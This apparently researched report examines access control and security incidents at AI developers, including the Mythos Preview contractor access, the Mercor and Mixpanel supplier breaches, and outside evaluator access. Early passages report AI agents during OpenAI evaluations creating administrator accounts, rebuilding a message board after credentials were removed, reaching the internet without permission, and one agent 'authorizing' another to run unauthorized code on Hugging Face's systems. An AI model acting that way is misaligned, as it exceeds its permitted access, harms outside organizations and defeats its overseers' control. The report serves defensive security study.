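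The monitoring tool still flagged unusual activity by the package server's accounts. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. They also found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from the Organization 1 account, and contacted Hugging Face so it could replace them. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them while responding to a break-in to its own systems.

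Hugging Face had announced that break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI had written to it the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Drawing on a conference talk by OpenAI, Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, writes that OpenAI recognized the connection when the two companies discussed the credentials and it learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. In its report, OpenAI more cautiously treats the two matching credentials as a sign that the incidents might be the same, and adds that its server name and the Organization 1 account also appeared in Hugging Face's investigation.

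### What the companies changed

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company revoked and rotated the affected credentials, began replacing others as a precaution, and advised users to replace their own tokens. According to noze, Hugging Face also blocked programs on its clusters from reaching the service that supplies cloud credentials to the machines they run on. An intruder who takes over a program can no longer use it to request the machine's credentials in addition to the program's own.

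OpenAI first removed the shared credential and later removed the package server from the research environment. It also moved the weights of the models involved to restricted storage and began changing the keys that protect them. Its longer plan mainly concerns network isolation, monitoring, model training and incident response. In that plan, OpenAI endorses least privilege as a fundamental but does not describe how research workloads will receive credentials in future, or whether each will have its own.

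The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry body, recommends narrow, short-lived credentials and strict limits on outgoing connections. It argues that the whole escalation ran through one piece of shared infrastructure with more access than it needed. This describes OpenAI's package server fairly well, but it leaves out the connector and the stored keys at Hugging Face. Narrower credentials at OpenAI would not have been enough on their own, since agents rebuilt their message board after the shared credential was gone. The Alliance's advice on monitoring may be more useful. It suggests examining the whole sequence of an agent's actions, because installing a package, looking up a credential and sending a request each look ordinary in isolation.

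### What employees could see

People at OpenAI had complained about broad access for years. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters, in an investigation published in The Indian Express, that staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some of those employees concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors than about security.

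Their main example was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository. Anyone who could open it could see the details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository's size and complexity may once have discouraged intruders, but an AI agent can now search through it all. The five people also said that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack.

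OpenAI replied that much of its most sensitive work is in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that the shared repository does not contain the model weights or all of the company's code. One of the five sources also said the company had restricted access to sensitive work. OpenAI's spokesperson, Elana Widmann, said it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states. One source said an executive reassigned a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers in August to improve its security infrastructure.

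Two break-ins at OpenAI show what an outsider can gain from access meant for every employee. In 2023 a hacker took details about the GPT-4 model, and OpenAI said he had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. In July 2026, three researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI broke into the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees with the help of an Anthropic model. The firm said they reached some internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to reduce the risk of similar attacks.

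### The charge against Abdulrahman Alfozan

In October 2026 US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations. The Tribune's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*, which relays the Justice Department's statements, reports that he had worked at the company since July 2025. According to the criminal complaint, staff found an encrypted recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September. Cameras had filmed Alfozan near the room on several dates, although he was not authorized to attend meetings there. Prosecutors say security staff found a similar recorder on 5 October in a bag he had left elsewhere in the building. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October.

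Prosecutors allege that Alfozan, a Saudi national, used his access as an employee to look up meeting rooms, executives' locations and meetings with outside partners in an internal productivity tool. Reuters, citing a court filing, reports that he also used an AI tool for employees to find documents about executives visiting Saudi Arabia and to learn which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. The filing also describes regular contact between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family who tried to recruit him for an AI venture.

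Prosecutors have yet to prove these allegations in court. National Herald's *US charges OpenAI engineer over alleged attempt to record confidential meetings* notes that the complaint does not establish any role for the Saudi government, and that the authorities have not publicly shown that any recording reached a foreign state. Alfozan remained in custody after his first court appearance on 13 October, and a detention hearing was scheduled for 19 October. The charge carries up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters' request for comment. OpenAI dismissed him and, according to The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Abdulrahman Alfozan?*, has no indication that he improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

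If the allegations are true, narrower permissions would have addressed only part of the problem. A company could restrict its internal search tool so that an engineer cannot see the travel plans of executives he does not work with. But a recorder hidden behind a television works without a login, so the defense against it is to control who enters the room.

### Open access or compartments

AI developers have reasons for giving staff wide access. A researcher who can read another team's code can reuse it, notice a mistake in it, or learn that an experiment has already failed. Reuters reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have tried to keep a fairly open research culture, partly to attract employees from a field rooted in academic publishing. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that with competition so tense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

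The alternative is to divide work into compartments, sets of files and systems that only named people can open, so that each stolen login or disloyal employee exposes less. Supporters of compartments can answer the argument from speed by saying that a company that moves quickly but loses its methods to a rival has funded the rival's progress as well as its own. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China.

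Defenders of openness can argue that compartments protect some secrets poorly. Some research methods can be explained in a few sentences, and colleagues talk. People locked out of a folder they need may also ask a friend for a copy or borrow a login, which leaves the company with shared credentials and less reliable access records. These are good reasons to give employees wider access to research ideas, but they apply much less to model weights, which nobody can pass on in conversation and few people need to copy.

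The best argument for openness is safety, since employees can raise the alarm only about problems they can see. The events at OpenAI only partly support this argument. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. The leaders who handled the server break-in on 5 July did not know about the board or understand its significance, and the evaluations resumed two days later. If more people had been able to see the team's observation, someone might have made the connection. But the team already had the access it needed to spot the problem, and the failure was in communication between the team and the people who could stop the tests. OpenAI's remedy includes clearer rules on when to escalate a concern and who can halt a run.

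Safety staff whose task is to look for problems across projects need to read widely, and least privilege allows this. A company can give them a role with broad read access and no permission to copy model weights. However, an intruder would value those accounts highly, and the managers who decide who holds them could leave out the people most likely to object.

### Approval by a second person

A company can require a second person to approve the most dangerous actions. An engineer who wants to copy a model's weights, for example, states what she needs, why and for how long, and someone else with the authority to judge the request approves or refuses it. If he approves, the system issues a credential for that one action, records both names and ends the access at the stated time. Neither a disloyal employee nor a thief with one stolen login can then complete the action alone.

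The burden of requiring approval depends on how often people have to ask. Suppose 200 researchers each make two requests a day and each request takes a reviewer three minutes. Reviewing would take 20 hours every day, not counting the time researchers spend waiting. Reviewers under that pressure start approving requests without reading them, so the requirement still delays work but no longer provides most of its protection. If the company requires approval only for copying weights or granting administrator rights, there might be a few requests a week, and a reviewer can consider each one carefully.

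An approval is also no safeguard unless the person giving it has authority and is independent of the request. One of the OpenAI agents reasoned that it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. The first agent's recorded reasoning reads "Wow crucial: GO authorization arrived!", and it went ahead. The second agent had no authority to approve anything and belonged to the same group effort.

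Software can take over some of the reviewing. OpenAI's coding product has a mode in which a separate model checks actions that require elevated permissions, then blocks risky ones or asks the user to confirm them. This mode was not running during the evaluations. OpenAI later tested it on records of the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. The company calls these experiments preliminary, and it was testing its own product on an incident it already understood. Unlike a human, a reviewing model can keep up with agents that act thousands of times a day, but agents that find ways around other controls may also find ways to mislead it.

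Any approval rule needs an exception for emergencies, such as an overnight outage when the only other approver is asleep. An intruder who has taken over an on-call engineer's account can also use that exception, so each use should alert several people at once, and the access it grants should expire within hours.

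## Contractors and outside evaluators with real access

Narrow permissions and second approvals are easiest to apply to a developer's own employees. Developers also give access to people who work for someone else, such as contractors who write test questions, companies trying out an unreleased model, and researchers at outside safety organizations. This access is harder to govern than staff access, even though everyone involved has agreed to it.

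Contractors' and outside evaluators' access is hard to secure partly because another employer hires, vets and supervises them. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warned investors in October 2026 that someone might seek a job there under a false identity to reach proprietary information. Anthropic can at least interview its own applicants, but for contractors a developer may have to rely on the vendor's checks. The vendor may also supply staff to rival developers.

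Contractors also tend to work on devices the developer doesn't manage. A company can require its own laptops to install updates and report malware, and it can examine them after a suspected leak. It usually has no right to do the same with a contractor's home computer, which others in the household may also use.

Vendors share accounts for the same reasons that teams inside a company do, but the developer may not notice, because several people using one account look like a single busy user. The developer also learns of departures from the vendor late, because the vendor's personnel office isn't connected to the developer's login system.

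### The Mythos Preview case

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 (The Standard, *Anthropics Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users*). The company considered the model too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release to the public. It offered the model to Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and other large companies through a program called Project Glasswing, and to about 40 more organizations, so they could repair their own software first.

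Two weeks later, on 21 April, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using Mythos since the day of the announcement. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person familiar with the matter and on documentation it had seen. The evidence included screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026).

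Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* contains a longer extract from Bloomberg's article. The forum was a private Discord channel whose members look for information about unreleased models, partly with bots that search GitHub and other unsecured sites. One member could use Anthropic's models and evaluation software through a company they had done contract work for. The group then guessed Mythos's web address from the format Anthropic had used for other models, helped by details leaked from Mercor, a supplier to several AI developers.

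Bloomberg's source said the group wanted to play with new models and didn't want to cause damage. The group had reportedly given Mythos no hacking tasks and had tried things like building simple websites, hoping Anthropic wouldn't notice. The source also said the group had access to many other unreleased Anthropic models.

Anthropic confirmed on 22 April that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through one of its third-party vendor environments, but it did not confirm the group's story. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company had detected no breach outside the vendor environment and no compromise of its own systems.

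| Claim | Who or what supports it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic was investigating access through a vendor environment | Anthropic |
| Nothing beyond that environment was affected | Anthropic, one day after the report |
| People outside the approved organizations could use Mythos | Screenshots and a live demonstration for Bloomberg |
| They used it regularly from 7 April | Bloomberg's unnamed source |
| They avoided hacking tasks | Bloomberg's unnamed source |
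| They could use other unreleased models | Bloomberg's unnamed source |

Anthropic's statement is less reassuring than it may sound, because the group wanted to use the model and could do so for two weeks without touching any other Anthropic system. Only the usage logs would show what the group asked Mythos to do, and Anthropic or its vendor would hold those logs.

Anthropic does not appear to have published the cause of the access or the date it ended. On 23 April, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported, citing Bloomberg, that the group still had access. The closest to a later explanation is The Next Web's account of Anthropic's feedback vendors, which says a few contractors obtained an API key and used Mythos Preview outside their assigned work. If this is the same episode, it suggests the people involved were still under contract, but it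 doesn't establish who first received the key or whether Mythos was part of anyone's assignment.

The risk of a leak may also grow with the number of people who have legitimate access. David Lindner, the security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the approved companies could probably use Mythos, and that this made a leak nearly inevitable. The formula for shared credentials supports his point in principle. If 2,000 people have access and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of sharing it in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 86%. By June, Anthropic was raising the number of organizations with access to about 200, according to Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

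However, the reported leak came through a contractor who evaluated models for Anthropic, so a shorter list of Glasswing partners might not have prevented it. Lindner also concluded that if a Discord group could access the model, China must already have done so. That is speculation, as he offered no evidence of a Chinese intrusion.

### Had the contractor's access expired?

Accounts of the case disagree about whether the contractor still worked for the vendor. Breached.company's *Mythos Inside* (2026) describes a contractor whose credentials "still functioned", which suggests they should already have been cancelled. But that article also dates the launch to 10 April, three days after it happened, so its details deserve little weight. Hackread's *Discord-Linked Group Accessed Anthropic’s Claude Mythos AI in Vendor Breach* (2026) describes someone currently employed at a contractor. The Decoder's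 *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* and SiliconANGLE also describe a contractor who was still working.

Bloomberg's wording allows both readings. The person "has permission" to use the models, and got it from a company for which they "have performed contract work". Hackread, citing Bloomberg's report, adds that the users exploited shared accounts and API keys at penetration testing vendors, which try to break into systems with the owners' consent. The extract of Bloomberg's report on Slashdot doesn't mention this.

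The right control depends on which version of events is correct. If the contract had ended, the credential was stale, and Anthropic needed prompt notice from the vendor and an expiry date that matched the contract. If the contractor was still working, neither would have helped, because the credential was supposed to be valid on 7 April. In that case, the contractor's access was too broad, the contractor misused it by sharing it, or both. If the group used a shared vendor account, Anthropic would first have needed individual accounts to find out who was responsible.

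Requiring separate permission for each model would have helped in all three situations. A credential issued for evaluating older models would not have given access to Mythos, whether or not its holder was still employed. The exception is a contractor whose assignment included Mythos, and the public reports don't settle whether this contractor's assignment did.

The Next Web argues that the group exploited the gap between Anthropic's controls and a vendor's more than it bypassed Anthropic's own security. This argument is only partly convincing, because weak controls at a vendor can explain how strangers came to use a contractor's access but not why that access extended to Mythos. Developers normally run unreleased models on servers they control and issue the credentials for using them. If Anthropic did so here, its own software accepted the group's requests.

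### Why an unlisted address doesn't keep people out

The group reportedly exploited no software flaw (eSecurity Planet, *Anthropic Probes Alleged Unauthorized Access to AI Security Tool Mythos*). It found Mythos at an address that no public page linked to. Companies name their systems by convention so that engineers can remember the names, but this also makes the names easy to guess. If there are 20 plausible names for a model, ten version labels and five endings, there are only 1,000 possible addresses, and a simple program can try them all in minutes.

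A long random address would prevent guessing, but it would still be a poor access control. Everyone who uses the model needs the address, so it becomes a shared credential, and copies accumulate in scripts, browser histories and server logs.

The server keeps strangers out by checking each request and refusing any account that lacks explicit permission for that model. With this check in place, Anthropic could have published the address in its announcement without giving strangers access.

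Ram Varadarajan, who runs Acalvio, which sells decoy systems for catching intruders, told SiliconANGLE that access controls are a policy, not an architecture, and that policies fail. He is right about a rule that only tells contractors not to look for unreleased models, but a server that refuses their requests enforces the rule even if they ignore it. Tim Mackey of the security firm Black Duck said that Anthropic's marketing had in effect challenged people to get in, which is a good reason to have such checks working before an announcement.

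### Controls for a contractor who wants to share

Ines, the contractor in the earlier example, leaked her key by accident. Suppose she now wants three friends to try the model she is testing. Controls designed to stop thieves are less effective here, because she will help her friends past each one.

**Named users.** The developer gives each contractor a separate account and does not let the vendor reassign it to another worker. The vendor supplies a list of names, and someone verifies that each person exists and works on the project. If the vendor runs the login, closing a worker's account there also ends that worker's access to the developer's systems. These steps take administrative work whenever the team changes, and vendors with high turnover will be tempted to skip them.

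Ines can still give her friends her password and read them the code from her phone. But the requests now appear under her name, and if the developer notices them, it knows whom to ask, which may deter her. Bloomberg's source asked to stay anonymous for fear of reprisal, so people around the group evidently expected consequences if someone identified them.

**Device-bound login.** The developer accepts a login only from a registered device. During registration, a security chip in Ines's laptop creates a private key, which never leaves the chip, and a matching public key, which the developer stores. At each login, the developer's server sends a fresh random number, the chip signs it with the private key, and the server checks the signature with the public key. Ines's password and phone code therefore don't work on any other machine.

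The session cookie needs the same protection, because it is normally a bearer token, which works for anyone who has a copy. The server can request a new signature from the chip every few minutes and end the session if none arrives. Some passkeys, which replace passwords, sync across a user's devices through a cloud account, so the developer would have to exclude those.

With a device-bound login, Ines can't just send her friends a credential. She can still lend them the laptop or use it to relay their requests, but all their traffic then comes through one machine registered to her, which is inconvenient for them and easier for the developer to notice. A developer could easily send prepared laptops to a hundred evaluators. Doing the same for the roughly 50,000 people on Anthropic's feedback platforms would be much harder, and most of them need only a web page for rating answers.

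**Developer-hosted workspaces.** Ines operates a computer in the developer's data center through a window on her own screen. The key to the model stays on that computer, which the developer can block from connecting to unapproved addresses. Since Ines receives only a picture of the remote screen, she has no key to paste into a script or send to a friend. She could still share her screen in a video call and type whatever her friends suggest, but they could use the model only as much as she was willing to type for them.

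Workspaces cost money, can feel slow, and make it hard for contractors to bring their own software. A developer that runs the workspace may also be able to see test questions that outside safety evaluators want to keep secret from it.

**Permission for each model.** The developer keeps a list of which accounts may use which models, and every new model starts with no accounts on it. Adding people takes a little time at launch, when teams are busiest. If Ines shares her access, her friends can reach only the model she is testing. This limit would have mattered in the Mythos case if the group really could use a range of unreleased models through one contractor's access.

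**Usage monitoring.** The developer watches for account use that doesn't fit the holder's task. Summer Fowler, a practitioner quoted in IANS's *Unauthorized Users Have Already Gained Access to Anthropic’s Mythos* (2026), recommends logging who got in, which model they accessed and why. If Ines's friends log in from three cities on the same evening, the network addresses reveal that they are sharing her account. If they all work through her laptop, the developer has to look at the number, timing and content of the requests.

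The Discord group apparently tried to evade monitoring by avoiding hacking. A monitor that looks only for dangerous prompts would not flag a request to build a simple website, and even a reviewer who knew the contractor's task might take it for an ordinary coding test. Monitoring prompts is also hard with a large workforce, because a monitor that wrongly flags one account in a thousand each day would raise 50 false alarms a day across 50,000 accounts. A narrower rule, such as an alert whenever an account with no Mythos project uses Mythos, would raise far fewer alarms without depending on the content of prompts.

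Jake Williams, another of the IANS practitioners, inferred from the lack of detection that Anthropic had restricted Mythos because the company was short of computing capacity, not because the model was dangerous. The evidence is too weak to support that conclusion, since a company can believe a model is dangerous and still monitor it badly.

### The case for giving evaluators deep access

Outside safety evaluators test whether a model could, for instance, help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a weapon. Some need to see more than most contractors do. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that developers often give evaluators too little access, information and time for a rigorous test. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's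 Claude Sonnet 4.5.

A voluntary European Union code for developers of general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't explain what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to clarify the term.

| Level | What evaluators get | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | They send prompts and read answers, with minimal background information | A minor update, or a new model that poses low systemic risk |
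| AL2 | They also see some of the model's internal values and substantial information about it | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | They can examine the model's internal workings in full and retrain it, with comprehensive information | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

The main argument for deeper access is that evaluators who can only send prompts may miss a dangerous capability. If a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, evaluators would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. A model generates text in small pieces and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. If the developer reveals those probabilities, evaluators can multiply the ones for the pieces in that answer to calculate how likely it is, without waiting for it to appear. They would have to repeat the calculation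 for other wordings of it.

Deeper access can also correct false alarms, because evaluators with more time and information can repeat a surprising test and find their own mistakes. Regulators and customers have more reason to trust a safety claim that someone outside the company has checked. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators keep access to the same version of a model after newer ones appear, so that others can reproduce the results. Keeping that access open would conflict with a security team's wish to end it as soon as a project finishes.

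Preparing for outside review can uncover problems. In July 2026, after scanning about 141,000 test records, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real organizations' systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff assembling material for review by METR, the nonprofit evaluator, found records the scan had missed. Those records revealed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents of similar or greater severity.

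The same incidents show a risk of working with outside evaluators. All four happened in tests built by one evaluation partner, and a setup error left the models connected to the internet. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. Anthropic attributed the first three incidents partly to a failure of operational security.

### What deep access could leak

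An evaluator with deep access can learn things that would help a rival or an attacker. Someone who studies the filters that block dangerous requests will learn where those filters fail. A dishonest evaluator could plan an attack using a version of the model that never refuses requests. Charnock and colleagues also warn that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another.

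Even the probabilities can reveal part of a model's architecture. A language model might calculate scores for 100,000 possible next pieces of text from an internal list of 8,000 numbers. The 100,000 scores can then vary in only about 8,000 independent ways. An evaluator who collects enough complete sets of scores can count those ways and learn the length of the internal list. A developer can make this harder by revealing only the few highest scores, but that makes the test less informative.

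Charnock and colleagues believe safeguards can probably control these risks. Evaluators could study a model's internal values through a restricted interface without receiving a copy of the weights. Their accounts could close automatically on a set date, and audit records could show which files they opened. A company could provide a supervised reading room for the most sensitive documents. Contracts would forbid disclosure and set out what each side may do.

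Other industries already use many of these measures for auditors and inspectors, so they are practical, but Charnock and colleagues did not test how well they work at an AI developer. The safeguards also take up the time of security staff, who may be in short supply. Technical methods for letting evaluators examine a model without exposing it remain cumbersome. For example, secure enclaves, which run a calculation inside a sealed part of a computer, still require all parties to be online at once.

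An evaluator who wants to share what she has learned is harder to stop than Ines. The developer can close her account, but she will still remember a design that takes two sentences to explain. To protect this kind of information, the developer has to rely on her honesty and her contract, or not tell her in the first place.

### METR inside Anthropic

Anthropic agreed in autumn 2026 to give METR's staff "employee-like access". The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that the agreement covers hardware, office space and internal tools and systems. Anthropic told employees to share information with METR except in certain categories, including model architectures, which it said were at high risk of leaking.

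If METR's researchers work on Anthropic's hardware under their own names, Anthropic can manage the devices and see who opened what, which could remove several of the usual problems with third parties. Anthropic still depends on METR to tell it when someone leaves. The researchers' access is also much broader than a labelling contractor's, so stealing one researcher's login could be about as serious as stealing an employee's.

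Leaving out architectures makes sense for security, but it creates a gap in the review. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read this text for signs of dangerous intentions. Some researchers fear that new architectures will let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. METR could notice that a model's written reasoning had become shorter or less informative, but without knowing the design, it might not be able to tell why or predict what the next model would do.

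OpenAI also ran a pilot in which researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said that OpenAI redacted some of the findings it could share. Access had caused friction before, when METR investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, while Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher there, worried that METR would see too little.

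### Three dismissals at OpenAI

In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed Korbak and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company and the researchers give very different explanations.

The Wall Street Journal traces the dispute to a 1 September article by the news site The Information. The article claimed that a new technique made OpenAI's latest model more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting confused, and within weeks the company was investigating a leak. Balesni says investigators named Ryan Greenblatt as the suspected source. Greenblatt had been Redwood's chief scientist and had helped METR examine records of the Hugging Face break-in. He denies giving confidential information to The Information.

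OpenAI says it did not dismiss the three for raising safety concerns, and that its investigation found they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report, says OpenAI also accused them of breaking policies more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company has not publicly described the information it says they mishandled.

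All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company, and they say OpenAI never explained the accusation in writing. Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood during their investigation. He says OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him over how he communicated with METR. Balesni says he was authorized to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal for keeping models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. He calls the stated grounds a pretext.

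Investigators found that some of the researchers had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for this purpose, but that using the app was not the only reason for the dismissals. Korbak calls disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. They limit what a thief can find on a stolen phone, but they also erase evidence that could have shown whether the researchers stayed within their authorization.

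Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. By her account, she had once needed access to the inbox for work and asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier, but it never did. She says she later opened a sensitive message by mistake, reported it immediately and did not pass on its contents. OpenAI's spokeswoman told The Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself. If Wang's account is accurate, removing the permission promptly would have prevented the incident.

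Outsiders can't tell from these statements whether any of the three leaked anything. The dispute may still affect evaluators' access, because evaluators depend on employees to answer their questions. Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. In an internal memo OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote that the company strongly agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which include continued work with outside evaluators.

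Korbak wants companies to set clear rules for how employees may communicate with auditors. A company could approve one encrypted channel for each evaluation, keep its messages for a fixed period and list in advance the subjects that employees may discuss. If an employee were accused of a leak, both the employee and the company could then point to the record. But employees may hesitate to use the channel to report that the company is hiding something if the company can read it at any time. The evaluator could instead hold the archive and release messages to the company only to check a specific allegation.

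## Suppliers that hold an AI company's data, keys or test systems

A supplier can suffer a break-in even if its staff follow all the rules and never share the logins the developer gave them. Someone who broke into the labelling firm that employs Ines could copy her test questions, her colleagues' work and any API keys the firm stores, without trying to log in to the developer's systems.

The two problems need different defenses. Named accounts, registered devices and usage monitoring help a developer control the people who log in to its own systems, but they don't protect files it has already sent elsewhere. The developer relies on the supplier's security to protect those files, though it can still decide how much data to send and how long the supplier may keep it.

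A break-in at a supplier can also expose more companies than a single worker can. Ines can expose only the developer whose project she works on, but her employer's servers may hold material from several competing developers.

### How a poisoned package reached Mercor

Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine, law and literature to produce training data for AI models. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among Mercor's customers. The breach that Mercor confirmed in spring 2026 began with LiteLLM, a free third-party library that Mercor used. LiteLLM connects programs to AI services, and users download it millions of times a day.

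*Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that automatically checked LiteLLM's code. Attackers had tampered with Trivy, and LiteLLM's system installed the bad copy because nobody had specified which version to use. The scanner ran in the same environment as the steps that publish new releases, so it could read the permanent publishing credentials stored there, though it didn't need them.

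On 24 March 2026 the attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious code searched for passwords, cloud keys and other secrets and sent them to the attackers. FutureSearch, an outside company, says in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that it was the first to report the problem to PyPI. PyPI blocked both versions about 40 minutes after the first one appeared.

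Even at one million downloads a day, there would be about 28,000 downloads in 40 minutes, though some would be of older, clean versions. Users of LiteLLM's official container image were not affected because the image pinned its packages to specific versions instead of installing the newest ones.

The attack spread from the Trivy scanner to a library and then to Mercor, a data supplier. An AI developer might not have known about Trivy even if it had vetted Mercor carefully.

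### What the attackers took from Mercor

Mercor confirmed on 1 April that it was one of thousands of companies affected by the LiteLLM attack. It said it had acted quickly to contain the incident and had hired outside investigators. Lapsus$, a group known for stealing data and demanding money for it, claimed to have Mercor's data. Another group, TeamPCP, is thought to have carried out the attack. Researchers at Wiz believe the two groups had begun to work together, but nobody has explained publicly how Lapsus$ got the data.

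| Point | Mercor's public position | Claims by others |
|---|---|---|
| Amount taken | No figure | Lapsus$: up to four terabytes according to Nolan, hundreds of gigabytes according to Smalley, in *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack* |
| Company data | Investigation under way | Lapsus$: source code and database records |
| Contractors' personal data | Disputes the lawsuits' claims as speculative | Plaintiffs: interview recordings, facial data and screenshots |
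| AI developers' data | No details | Unconfirmed reports: customers' datasets and information about secret projects |

Lapsus$ published samples that appeared to include Slack data, internal support tickets and two videos of contractors talking with Mercor's AI systems. If genuine, the samples show that somebody took internal data, but not how much they took or whether it included developers' secrets. Lapsus$, as an extortion group, has a reason to exaggerate what it holds. Mercor also has a reason to say little, because it faces lawsuits. Plaintiffs had filed at least seven class actions by 23 April, according to PYMNTS's *AI Startup Mercor Faces Lawsuit Over Data Breach* (2026).

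Meta paused its work with Mercor after the breach, and a spokesperson later confirmed this to The Wall Street Journal. OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor while it checked whether the breach had exposed its proprietary datasets, and it said user data was unaffected, according to Benzinga, which cited Wired. Anthropic was also investigating, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

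The Next Web considers training methods the most sensitive material at stake, as its headline suggests. This is plausible, because the instructions given to experts describe what a developer wants its next model to learn and how the developer will judge the answers. A rival could use those instructions without stealing any model weights. Suspending work keeps new material away from a compromised supplier, but it can't recover what the attackers already have. According to the security company Halborn (2026), information from the leak later helped outsiders gain access to Mythos Preview.

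### Mixpanel and OpenAI's API customers

A breach at a supplier can cause trouble even if the supplier holds none of the developer's secrets. OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, to measure how people used the website where customers manage their API accounts. Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* reports that the company detected a "smishing" campaign, or phishing by text message, on 8 November 2025. OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) dates Mixpanel's discovery to 9 November and says an intruder exported a dataset about OpenAI's users.

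The dataset could include names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and account identifiers. OpenAI said the breach exposed no passwords, API keys, chats or payment details. But the data was well suited to phishing for credentials. An attacker who knows that someone has an OpenAI API account can send them a convincing warning about it, with a link to a fake login page.

Mixpanel told OpenAI that it was investigating, but it didn't hand over the affected dataset until 25 November, 16 days after it had discovered the breach, according to OpenAI. OpenAI published its notice the next day. In December it said the breach had also affected some ChatGPT users who had submitted help requests or logged in to the API website. It said it had notified them at the same time as everyone else.

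OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel, began wider reviews of its suppliers and raised its security requirements for them. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack*, OpenAI was not the only customer affected. Mixpanel shared few technical details, so outsiders can't tell which login protections its employees had or whether hardware keys would have stopped the attack.

### How a supplier can act when nobody logs in

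Suppliers often connect directly to their customers' systems through OAuth grants. Drift, a sales chat agent owned by the software company Salesloft, is a good example from outside AI development. Companies put Drift on their websites to talk to potential buyers, and many let it connect to Salesforce, a service that stores sales and support records. In general, such a connection works like this:

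1. An administrator at the customer asks to connect the two services. Salesforce has her log in, with a second factor if the company requires one, and shows her the permissions Drift wants.
2. She approves, and Salesforce issues Drift a short-lived access token and a longer-lived refresh token.
3. Drift sends the access token with every request. When that token expires, Drift uses the refresh token to get another.

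After the administrator approves the connection, nobody has to log in again. Drift can save a conversation while she is asleep or even after she has left the company. This is why companies use OAuth grants, but it also means that her second factor protects only the initial approval.

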